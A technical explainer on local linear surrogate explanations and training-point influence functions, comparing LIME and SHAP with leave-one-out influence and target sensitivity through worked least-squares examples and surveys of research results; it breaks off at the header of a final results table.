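# Local linear explanations of black-box predictions from training-point influence, compared with LIME and SHAP

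## What a local linear explanation says

A local linear explanation is a short list of numbers that describes how a complex predictive model behaves near one input. Each number is the rate at which the model's output changes with one feature of the input, such as a patient's temperature or the presence of a word in an email. People want such descriptions because many accurate models have too many internal parts for anyone to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor who sees this list can use medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction.

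Their method, LIME, is among the most widely used ways to produce such lists, as is the related method SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Both change the input and record what happens to the output. Another line of work, with roots in the regression diagnostics of around 1980, measures how much a prediction depends on each training example. This gives scores for examples, and turning them into numbers for features takes an extra step.

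### The surrogate and its coefficients

A black box is a trained model whose outputs anyone can obtain but whose workings are too complex to interpret directly. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which the user can only feed in an input and observe the output. Here f(x) denotes the model's output for input x, which for a classifier is usually the probability of one class. The query point, x₀, is the input whose prediction needs explaining.

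A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box. The surrogate here is linear:

g(x) = a + b·(x − x₀)

The term b·(x − x₀) multiplies each feature's difference from its value at the query point by that feature's coefficient and adds up the results. At the query point every difference is zero, so a is the surrogate's output there.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and the query is an applicant with an income of 40 (in thousands) and debts of 10. A surrogate might read

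g = 0.30 + 0.01 × (income − 40) − 0.02 × (debts − 10).

Near this applicant, an extra $1,000 of income raises the surrogate's output by 0.01 if debts stay the same, and an extra $1,000 of debt lowers it by 0.02 if income stays the same. The size of each coefficient depends on the feature's units. If income were measured in single dollars, its coefficient would be 0.00001 even though the model is the same, so ranking features by coefficient makes sense only when they are on a common scale.

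The coefficients also describe how the model responds to its inputs, not what causes outcomes in the world. Typing a higher income into the bank's software changes only that input, whereas earning more might also change the applicant's debts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation. They add that most methods of this family yield causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that users rarely state those assumptions.

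Weighted least squares is the usual way to find a and b. The analyst picks some inputs z₁, …, zₘ, runs the black box on each, assigns each a non-negative weight wᵢ, and chooses the a and b that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²

An input with weight 10 counts as much as ten copies of an input with weight 1, and an input with weight zero drops out. The target in each term is the black box's output and not the true outcome, so the fit needs no labels. With a single feature the solution is

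b = Σ wᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(f(zᵢ) − f̄) / Σ wᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²  and  a = f̄ − b(z̄ − x₀),

where z̄ and f̄ are the weighted averages of the inputs and the outputs. With d features the problem comes down to d + 1 linear equations. They have a single solution only if the inputs vary enough. Where two features always rise and fall together, the equations fix their combined effect but leave open how to split it between them.

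The chosen inputs and their weights make up the fitting distribution. The coefficients depend heavily on this distribution, but nothing so far determines what it should be.

### Why "local" needs a stated region

The function f(x) = x² has value 1 and slope 2 at the query point x₀ = 1, so its tangent there is 1 + 2(x − 1). The tangent gives 1.2 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21, and 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The error is (x − 1)², so it quadruples each time the distance from the query point doubles. It is at most 0.01 only between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1.

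Fitting a line by least squares to the same function at x = 1, 2 and 3, with equal weights, gives 0.67 + 4(x − 1), which is twice as steep.

| x | x² | Tangent at 1 | Line fitted at 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 8.67 |

Both slopes are correct. The function rises at a rate of 2 near 1, and at an average rate of 4 between 1 and 3. The slope also depends on the weights. If the three inputs have weights of 100, 10 and 1, the slope falls to about 3.3. Even the sign can change, since a line fitted evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 has a slope of −2, although the function is rising at 1.

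Always reporting the tangent would avoid the choice, but for many black boxes the tangent is uninformative. The output of a decision tree moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. For smooth models, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we know only that a model is differentiable, its slope at x₀ does not constrain its predictions at any finite set of other inputs drawn at random. The proof changes the function inside a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ to give it any chosen slope there, while leaving its values at the other inputs unchanged. The slope becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast it can change. For example, the slope of x² changes by 2 for each unit of x, so we can say how far its tangent holds.

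Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a related result for surrogates in general. Each type of surrogate has a smallest worst-case error that it can achieve over all inputs. However well a surrogate of that type fits the black box in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. For example, every straight line differs from x² by at least 0.5 somewhere between 1 and 3, even if it fits almost perfectly near 1. The paper concludes that it is futile to look for the "best" explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood. Choosing the neighbourhood is a separate and harder problem.

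### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's over a stated set of inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measures its opposite, disagreement, as the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over an evaluation distribution, which need not be the distribution used for fitting. In the example above, the tangent's average squared error is 0.00002 when x ranges evenly from 0.9 to 1.1, and 5.67 over the three inputs 1, 2 and 3. The fitted line's errors are 0.127 and 0.22. A fidelity score therefore means little without its evaluation distribution, since the tangent has the lower error on the first and the fitted line has the lower error on the second.

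Real surrogates can also fit worse near the query point than over the whole neighbourhood. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 query points on its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Around each he fitted a logistic surrogate, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. The average squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 of the query point, a typical error of about 0.33 in probability. Only 4.3% of the sampled inputs were that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. Compared with a constant prediction, the surrogate reduced squared error by about 74% overall but only 26% near the query point. All 50 query points were on the decision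 boundary, so the pattern could be different for points well inside one class.

A local linear explanation usually fits the model less well as the neighbourhood widens. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) tested LIME on a wine dataset with 13 features and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model. The root mean squared error was 0.009 at a neighbourhood width of 0.1 and 0.848 at a width of 4. The second error is larger than a constant answer of 0.5 could produce, because the outputs are probabilities and 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The error does not always rise with width. For a random forest on their diabetes data, it fell from 0.141 at a width of 0.3 to 0.105 at a width of 1 before rising again.

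High fidelity does not show that the black box is any good. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes fidelity as accuracy measured against the black box's own outputs, so a surrogate that copies the model's errors scores well. This is often useful, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should expose its faults. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

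Surrogates with different coefficients can fit the black box about equally well. For 250 queries to a random forest trained on census records, Burger compared surrogates fitted to real combinations of feature values with surrogates fitted to the same values after shuffling each feature separately. The feature with the largest coefficient changed in 20.4% of cases, but fidelity barely changed, with the average squared disagreement on nearby held-out records rising from 0.00642 to 0.00656. Some of the changes in the top feature were sampling noise, since a fresh draw from the unshuffled records changed it in 8% of cases. The rest came from shuffling.

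### Removing a feature and removing a training point

In the newsgroup example, the classifier relied on the word "Posting" because of a pattern in its training data. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. A large coefficient on "Posting" shows that the classifier relied on the word but does not identify the training messages that led it to do so.

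One way to explain a prediction is to remove a feature from the input and see how the output changes, without changing the model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, rest on some version of this idea. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst usually sets the feature to zero or some other default, or averages the output over values drawn from data. A few of the 26 methods instead train a new model without the feature, so they compare two different models.

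Another way to explain a prediction is to remove a training example, retrain the model, and measure how the prediction for the same input changes. This change is the training point's leave-one-out influence. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, present this as a question about where the model came from, which explanations of a fixed model leave out. Retraining once per point usually takes too much computation, so in practice researchers estimate the influence. Retraining also requires the training set and the learning procedure, which are not available for a black box in the strict sense, where one can only supply inputs and observe outputs.

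*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares removing input features, which gives one score per feature, with removing training points, which gives one score per point. A model with 13 features and 10,000 training examples therefore has 13 feature scores and 10,000 training-point scores, and no rule of arithmetic converts the 10,000 into the 13.

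Training points can influence a prediction even when the input's features do not. Suppose a model ignores its input and always predicts the average training label, and its three training points, at x = 1, 2 and 3, have labels 2, 4 and 9. It predicts 5 everywhere. Removing the point labelled 9 lowers the prediction to 3, removing the point labelled 2 raises it to 6.5, and removing the point labelled 4 raises it to 5.5. Every training point has influence, but the correct coefficient for x is zero. In one variant of their method, Koh and Liang do consider how the model would change if a feature of a training example had been slightly different, but a local linear explanation concerns the features of the query.

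Evidence from language models also suggests that the words most important to a prediction are a poor guide to its most influential training examples, and vice versa. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, scored both the words of a query and the training examples behind its prediction. In judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, training examples that contained the query's most important word tended to be more influential. They tended to be less influential when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The second test used just 30 queries, so the reversal is only suggestive.

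Getting coefficients from influence requires bringing the features back in. The most direct way is an influence-weighted fit, which runs the black box on its own training points and fits the linear surrogate to those outputs, with the largest weights on the points that most affect the query's prediction. This works for the crude model above. Its output is 5 at every training point, so any set of positive weights gives a slope of zero, whereas a line fitted with equal weights to the labels would have a slope of 3.5. When the black box is curved, the weights matter. If the influential training points for a query at x = 1 were at 2 and 3, a linear fit to x² would have a slope of 5, while the slope at the query is 2. The approach therefore assumes that the black box behaves the same way at the training points that shaped a prediction as it does at the query, which the definition of influence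 does not guarantee.

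## Measuring the effect of removing one training point

If f₋ⱼ denotes the model retrained without training point j, the leave-one-out influence of j on the prediction at x is

f₋ⱼ(x) − f(x).

A negative value means the prediction falls when the point is removed. Many papers track the model's loss at x instead, which measures how wrong the prediction is. Computing the loss requires the true label of x, which is usually unknown for a new query, so the change in the prediction is more useful for explanations.

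*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea of measuring one training point's effect to statisticians who wanted to know how far a single odd data point could move a fitted line. For least squares, a short formula gives the exact answer, so the statisticians didn't have to refit the line for every point.

### An exact formula for least squares

Here the least-squares line is the model itself, fitted to the training labels with equal weights. The residual of point j is its label minus the model's prediction, rⱼ = yⱼ − f(xⱼ). For the four points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), the line is 3x − 1. Its predictions are −1, 2, 5 and 8, so the residuals are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

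Every prediction of such a line is a weighted sum of the training labels. Let K(x, j) be the weight on label j in the prediction at x. For a straight line,

K(x, j) = 1/n + (x − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where n is the number of training points and x̄ is their average input. Evaluating K at the training inputs gives an n × n table, which statisticians call the hat matrix because it turns the labels y into the fitted values ŷ ("y-hat"). With several features the hat matrix is X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where each row of X holds one training point's features and a 1 for the intercept. The diagonal entry K(j, j) is the point's leverage, which is how far the line moves at xⱼ when yⱼ rises by one unit. Points far from the average input have high leverage.

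Removing point j changes the prediction at x by

−K(x, j) rⱼ / (1 − K(j, j)).

The formula holds because removing point j has the same effect as changing its label from yⱼ to f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), the value at xⱼ of the line fitted without it. With that label, the point lies exactly on that line and adds no error, so least squares on all n points gives the same line. Changing the label moves the prediction at x by K(x, j) times the change. At x = xⱼ, this makes the gap between yⱼ and the new line rⱼ / (1 − K(j, j)), and substituting that gap into the expression for general x gives the formula.

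In the example, the point (3, 9) has leverage 0.7, a residual of 1, and a weight of 0.4 in the prediction at x = 2. Removing it changes that prediction by −0.4 × 1 / (1 − 0.7) = −1.33, from 5 to 3.67. Refitting to the other three points confirms this, giving the least-squares line 2x − 1/3, which is 3.67 at x = 2. The table gives the same calculation for each point, along with an estimate that the next subsection derives.

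| Removed point | Residual | Weight K(2, j) | Leverage | Exact change at x = 2 | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.33 | −0.1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.29 | +0.2 |
| (2, 4) | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.43 | +0.3 |
| (3, 9) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −1.33 | −0.4 |

The training point at the query, (2, 4), has about a third of the influence of (3, 9). All four residuals have the same size, so the difference comes from the weights and leverages.

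A point with a residual of zero has no influence, however close it is to the query. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, illustrate this with a curve that passes exactly through a training point next to the query, so removing the point leaves the curve unchanged. They regard this as a flaw, because the point and its neighbours jointly support the prediction, and they propose to measure influence by moving all the labels gradually from an uninformative baseline to their true values. Zero is still the correct value for the effect of removing that one point. If the labels in the example were 0, 1, 2 and 3, all four points would lie on a line and each would have zero influence, even though together they determine the line.

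### The influence function

Most models have no exact deletion formula. The influence function is an approximation that needs only the trained model and the derivatives of its loss. Let θ be the model's parameters, L(zᵢ, θ) its loss on training point zᵢ, and R(θ) the average loss over the n training points. The derivation begins with these assumptions:

- Training has found parameters θ̂ that minimise R, so the gradient of R, its vector of slopes with respect to the parameters, is zero there.
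- The loss is twice differentiable.
- R is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and the matrix of its second derivatives at θ̂, the Hessian H, has an inverse.

Now give point j a little extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) minimise R(θ) + ε L(zⱼ, θ). Each point has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n removes the point. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

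Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂).

This is how fast the parameters move as the weight on point j grows. The chain rule turns it into a rate for the prediction, −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters. Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removal:

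f₋ⱼ(x) − f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂).

The last step also assumes that the prediction changes at a nearly constant rate from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n.

For least squares, the estimate is −K(x, j) rⱼ, which is the exact formula without the division by 1 − K(j, j). In the last column of the table, the estimate for (3, 9) is −0.4, while the true change is −1.33, and the two least influential points swap places in the ranking. A dataset of only four points is an extreme case, however. The leverages always add up to the number of fitted coefficients, so with 14 coefficients and 10,000 points the average leverage is 0.0014, and leaving out the division matters only for points with unusually high leverage.

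The main computational obstacle is the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Koh and Liang avoid building it. For each query, they use only products of the Hessian with other vectors to solve for the vector H⁻¹∇f(x), or its equivalent for the loss. Scoring each training point then takes one dot product of that vector with the point's gradient.

Estimating influence instead of retraining can save a lot of time even for small models. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) reports a test on simulated observations for the Ariel space telescope, using five training sets of 6,810 points each. Computing all the influences took 75 seconds, whereas retraining without each point in turn would have taken about 24 hours. The model's output layer was a form of linear regression, for which the Hessian is easy to obtain.

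### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017 and checked their estimates against retraining. They first used logistic regression, which satisfies the method's assumptions, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

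The next test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, whose loss is not convex and whose training had not converged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. This was encouraging, but the test was easy because retraining started from the trained weights instead of a random start, and the comparison left out the many points with small effects.

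The estimates were less accurate in later tests on neural networks. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi found that they often failed to predict the effect of retraining and called them "fragile". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Deep networks violate several of the assumptions at once, and researchers disagree about which violations matter most.

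One possible cause is non-convexity. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the Hessian at the end of training often has negative eigenvalues, meaning directions in which the loss curves downwards. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report an image classifier whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation used in training was around 0.0001. Making every eigenvalue positive would require a λ above about 5, which would change the problem considerably. Many researchers now replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues, and add damping to that, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

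Schioppa and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to predicting the effect of retraining is the divergence of training runs, not a lack of convexity. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point close to the original one, and that the influence function correctly gives its direction. But retraining may not reach that point. Two training runs whose losses differ only slightly can drift apart, and in their experiments the gap grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. The influence estimates were accurate for a limited amount of further training and then became less accurate, even with all randomness removed. Schioppa and colleagues used this short-term accuracy to correct wrong predictions with a few training steps on the influential examples.

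Randomness in training is a separate problem because it affects the quantity being estimated as well as the estimate. Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives different predictions, since the initial weights and the order of the data vary. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, 2023) measured how often the effect of one training image can be distinguished from this noise. They trained a small network ten times with each image and ten times without it, saved five versions from each run, and tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero.

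With 150 training images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.331 when the initial weights varied. By convention, an effect with a p-value above 0.05 is not clearly distinguishable from noise. With 500 colour photographs, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. Larger models also gave noisier results. For a vision transformer on the digits, the average was 0.786 when only the data order varied. Some pairs of training and test images had a stable effect, but they were rare. None of the estimation methods tested, including influence functions, gave average scores that correlated with the average effect of retraining.

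### What the estimates describe instead

If influence functions fail to predict retraining, they may still be accurate about something else. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the two into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence function describes a change near the existing ones.
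- Damping holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- Retraining often continues to improve a network that had not converged, which has nothing to do with the removed point.
- The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight one.
- Solving for H⁻¹ involves numerical error.

Across several kinds of tasks, the last two parts were usually at least ten times smaller than the others. Most of the disagreement therefore came from comparing the estimate with the wrong quantity. Bae and colleagues propose a better match, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

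(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ*)) − (1/n) L(zⱼ, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²,

where θ* is the network's current weights and D measures how far its outputs have moved from their current values. Minimising this raises the loss on point j while keeping the outputs on the training set, and the weights themselves, close to what they were. For least squares with λ = 0 it gives exactly the leave-one-out result, so in the four-point example it returns 3.67. For neural networks the two differ, and influence functions track the proximal version well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models.

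This change of target suits the question of why a particular trained model made a prediction, because a network retrained from a new random start may predict something different for unrelated reasons. However, the result no longer describes what would have happened without the training point. Roger (2023), in *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, objects that people still advertise influence functions as showing this. At the time, he saw no strong evidence that they reliably predict the effect of changing a training set, though he accepted that they help to find mislabelled examples. In one test with 10% of digit labels changed, about 60% of the wrong labels were among the 10% of points that the method flagged as most suspicious. In a later comment, he pointed to possible evidence that a newer version predicts what happens when a model trains on a random half of its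 data.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, defend the link between influence functions and retraining. They argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Because training is random, a dataset produces a distribution of models, and removing a point shifts that distribution slightly. Detecting the shift takes many retraining runs, so a poor match with a single run is weak evidence against the estimate. They prove that if training runs long enough and settles into a local minimum, adding the influence-function correction to trained models gives approximate samples from the retrained distribution. The proof does not require convexity, but it ignores changes along directions in which the loss is flat. These changes had little effect on predictions in their tests.

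Their theorem also requires the training steps to get smaller over time, along with other conditions that keep the process stable. These requirements may explain how the theorem can hold despite the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed. The theorem does not make the individual scores in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment reliable, since even the averages failed to match there.

The distributional view also makes "influence" ambiguous. In one of Mlodozeniec and colleagues' examples, removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made retrained models' predictions vary much more. A ranking by average change would miss this training point.

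The most direct recent test on language models removes a whole category of training text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained matching models without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on the full text got right and checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

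For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training examples had the right pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, whereas a standard keyword search found the right pattern every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other top-ranked examples were indirectly relevant, such as a sentence that mentioned only Paris when the fact was that Paris is the capital of France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for facts mentioned just one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. High influence is therefore some evidence of relevance, though often indirect relevance. The experiment used one training run per setting, so it does not show how much the rankings would change with another random start.

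### Removing several points at once

Predictions often depend on groups of similar training points, and the effect of removing a group can differ greatly from the sum of the individual effects. If the four-point example contained (3, 9) twice, the prediction at x = 2 would be 5.24. Removing one copy would lower it by only 0.24, because the line would still be fitted to the other copy. Removing both would lower it by 1.57, more than three times the sum of the two separate effects.

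Least squares again has an exact formula. For a group U, the change at x is

−K(x, U) (I − K(U, U))⁻¹ r_U,

where K(x, U) lists the group's weights in the prediction, r_U lists its residuals, K(U, U) is the part of the hat matrix for the group, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of K(U, U) off the diagonal describe how the points affect one another. Adding up individual influences ignores them.

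For other models, the simplest estimate for a group adds up the influence functions of its individual points. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, explain that this becomes less accurate for larger groups because it omits a second-order term. That term grows with the square of the fraction of the data removed, so it is tiny for one point in 10,000 but not for half of them. They derived a correction that includes the term. When they removed half the training images from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by over 55%. For deep networks, neither the sum nor the corrected estimate was good.

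*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the curvature of the quantity being measured, such as the test loss, rather than correcting the estimate of how the parameters move, as Basu and colleagues do. The term compares every pair of points in the group and is large when both push the model in similar directions. In tests on groups of similar examples, across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between the simple sum and actual retraining ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero in the harder cases. Adding the term raised the correlation in all six, by as much as 0.67.

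This improvement may not carry over to explanations of predictions, because the experiments measured changes in average test loss. In linear regression the prediction is a linear function of the parameters, so it has no curvature and the extra term is zero. The term would not reduce the error for the duplicated point above, which comes entirely from misestimating how far the line moves.

If many near-identical training points together determine a prediction, each can have a small leave-one-out influence because the others remain when it is removed. Any fit that weights points by their individual influence could then give the whole cluster little weight, even when it lies right next to the query.

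## Writing a prediction as a weighted sum over training points

The variables in a linear explanation do not have to be features. They can be training points, in which case the prediction is a sum with one term per point. For a least-squares line this sum is exact. In the four-point example, the prediction at x = 2 is

0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 5,

where each weight K(2, j) multiplies the label of point j. The weights describe how the prediction would respond if the training labels changed and the query stayed the same. Raising the label of (3, 9) by one unit would raise the prediction by 0.4. This is not a slope with respect to any feature.

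Each term's share of the prediction depends on where the label scale starts. The term for (3, 9) is 3.6 of the 5, or 72%. If every label were 10 higher, the weights would not change, but the prediction would be 15 and the term for that point would be 7.6, or 51%.

### Models that are exactly linear in the labels

Several other models also predict a weighted sum of the training labels. A regression tree predicts the average label of the training points in the same leaf as the query, so each of the n points in that leaf has weight 1/n. A random forest averages such trees and therefore averages their weights. Kernel ridge regression predicts from similarities between inputs, and its weights are k(x)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹. Here k(x) lists the query's similarity to each training point, G holds the similarities among the training points, and λ is the strength of the regularization penalty.

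Gradient boosting is harder because each tree learns from the errors of the trees before it. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, show that its predictions are still exactly linear in the labels if the loss is squared error and the splits in the trees stay fixed. Boosting starts by predicting the average label everywhere. Each tree then adds the average residual in its leaf, multiplied by a learning rate λ. If Kₜ is the table of weights after t trees and Wₜ is the table that averages over the leaves of tree t, then

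Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + λ Wₜ (I − Kₜ₋₁).

In the four-point example, the starting prediction is 3.5, with a weight of 0.25 on each label. Suppose the first tree puts x = 0 and 1 in one leaf and x = 2 and 3 in the other, and the learning rate is 0.5. The residuals in the second leaf are 0.5 and 5.5, which average 3, so the prediction at x = 2 rises by 1.5 to 5. The weights become 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375, with more weight on the two points in the query's leaf. With more trees, some weights can turn negative, because each tree is fitted to the labels minus the earlier predictions, which also depend on the labels.

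The full table of weights is too large to store for big datasets. For a million training points it would take 8 terabytes. Geertsema and Lu instead work backwards through the trees to get the weights for one prediction at a time. With 10 million training points and 100 trees, getting the weights for ten predictions took 121 seconds.

The weights are exact only while the splits stay fixed. In practice, changing a label can change the splits, and removing a point also changes its weight in the loss. Geertsema and Lu therefore tested how well their weights identify the points whose removal matters. On 20 regression datasets, they removed the 0.1% to 2% of training points with the largest weights for a given prediction, retrained the model, and measured how far that prediction moved. Their method had the largest average effect on 14 datasets, but it was clearly better than every other method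 on only five.

This result is surprisingly good for weights that ignore residuals, since removing one point from a least-squares fit changes the fit by an amount exactly proportional to that point's residual. One possible reason is that the test often removes many points together, and a group can matter even when each of its points has little influence alone.

Some models' predictions cannot be written as an exact weighted sum of the training labels. Boosted classifiers trained with the usual logistic loss start from the log-odds of the positive class, which is not a weighted sum of the labels. Geertsema and Lu also prove that ordinary neural networks have no fixed table of weights that works for all possible labels. For these models, the weights can only describe how predictions respond to small changes in the training labels.

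### Target sensitivity and its relation to influence

Target sensitivity is the change in a prediction per unit change in one training label. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, collect these sensitivities in a matrix J, with a row for each prediction and a column for each training point. For least squares, J contains the weights K(x, j). For other models, J gives a first-order approximation, so if the labels change by small amounts Δy₁, …, Δyₙ, the prediction at x changes by about J(x, 1)Δy₁ + … + J(x, n)Δyₙ.

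They prove that J differs from influence by exactly one factor, which for the most common losses is the residual. Let s(x) be the model's raw output. For squared error this is the prediction, and for logistic loss it is the log-odds of the positive class. The loss on a training point with label y is ½(s − y)² in the first case and log(1 + eˢ) − ys in the second. Let the residual r be y − s for squared error, and the label minus the predicted probability for logistic loss. Then both losses have the same gradient with respect to the parameters:

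∇L(zⱼ, θ) = −rⱼ ∇s(xⱼ).

Raising the label yⱼ by one unit raises rⱼ by one unit, so it changes this gradient by −∇s(xⱼ).

As in the derivation of the influence function, the gradient of the training objective must stay zero after a small change in yⱼ, which requires H (dθ̂/dyⱼ) − (1/n)∇s(xⱼ) = 0. Solving for the change in the parameters and applying the chain rule to the prediction gives

J(x, j) = (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇s(xⱼ).

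The influence function changes the point's weight instead of its label. It therefore has the full loss gradient, −rⱼ ∇s(xⱼ), where J has only −∇s(xⱼ), and the effect of the weight on the prediction is

I(x, j) = J(x, j) rⱼ.

In matrix form this is I = J diag(r), where diag(r) is the diagonal matrix of residuals. Removing training point j lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect of removal is −J(x, j) rⱼ. To first order, removing a point has the same effect as changing its label to the model's output. The identity requires an invertible Hessian and a model trained until the gradient is zero. It also holds for any approximation to the Hessian, provided I and J are computed with the same one.

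The quantities are easy to compare for the prediction at x = 2 in the four-point example.

| Training point | Target sensitivity | Term in the weighted sum | Estimated effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| (2, 4) | 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| (3, 9) | 0.4 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The last column sums to zero because refitting a least-squares model to its own residuals gives zero everywhere. Influence therefore cannot be used to break down the prediction.

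A point that the model fits closely has little removal influence, even when changing its label would strongly affect the prediction. With the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, every point has zero removal influence, but the target sensitivities are the same as before because they depend only on the inputs. Changing the last label from 3 to 4 would raise the prediction from 2 to 2.4.

This matters when people use influence to decide which labels to check or change. According to Geertsema and Geertsema, one published method for reducing unfairness ranked training points by influence and then flipped the labels of those at the top. They identify three ways in which influence goes wrong as a guide to label changes:

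- It shrinks towards zero as the model fits the training data more closely.
- Its sign depends on the sign of the residual, so it often predicts a shift in the wrong direction.
- In classification with several classes, it gives one number per training point. It predicts the same shift whether a handwritten 4 becomes a 9 or a 1.

We can also quantify the second problem exactly. Suppose we pick a training point at random and change its label by a random amount that averages zero. The correlation between the shifts predicted by influence and by J is μ/√(μ² + σ²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the residuals, weighted by the squared sensitivities. In the original four-point example, two residuals are 1 and two are −1, and the correlation at x = 2 is only 0.13.

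### Tests of both quantities against refitting

Geertsema and Geertsema tested the two quantities on small neural networks with one hidden layer. They changed one training label at a time and refitted the network. They moved numerical labels up or down by 0.1 to 1 standard deviation, and shifted 1% to 30% of a class label to another class. They did five runs per dataset, each with 100 such changes, or 20 for the handwritten digits.

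They then compared the actual shift in each prediction with the shifts that J and influence predicted, using R² as the score. R² is 1 when the predicted shifts are exactly right, 0 when they do no better than always guessing the average shift, and negative when they do worse. The table gives the median R² over predictions, averaged over the five runs.

| Dataset | Training points | R² of J | R² of influence | Correlation of influence with actual shifts |
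|---|---|---|---|---|
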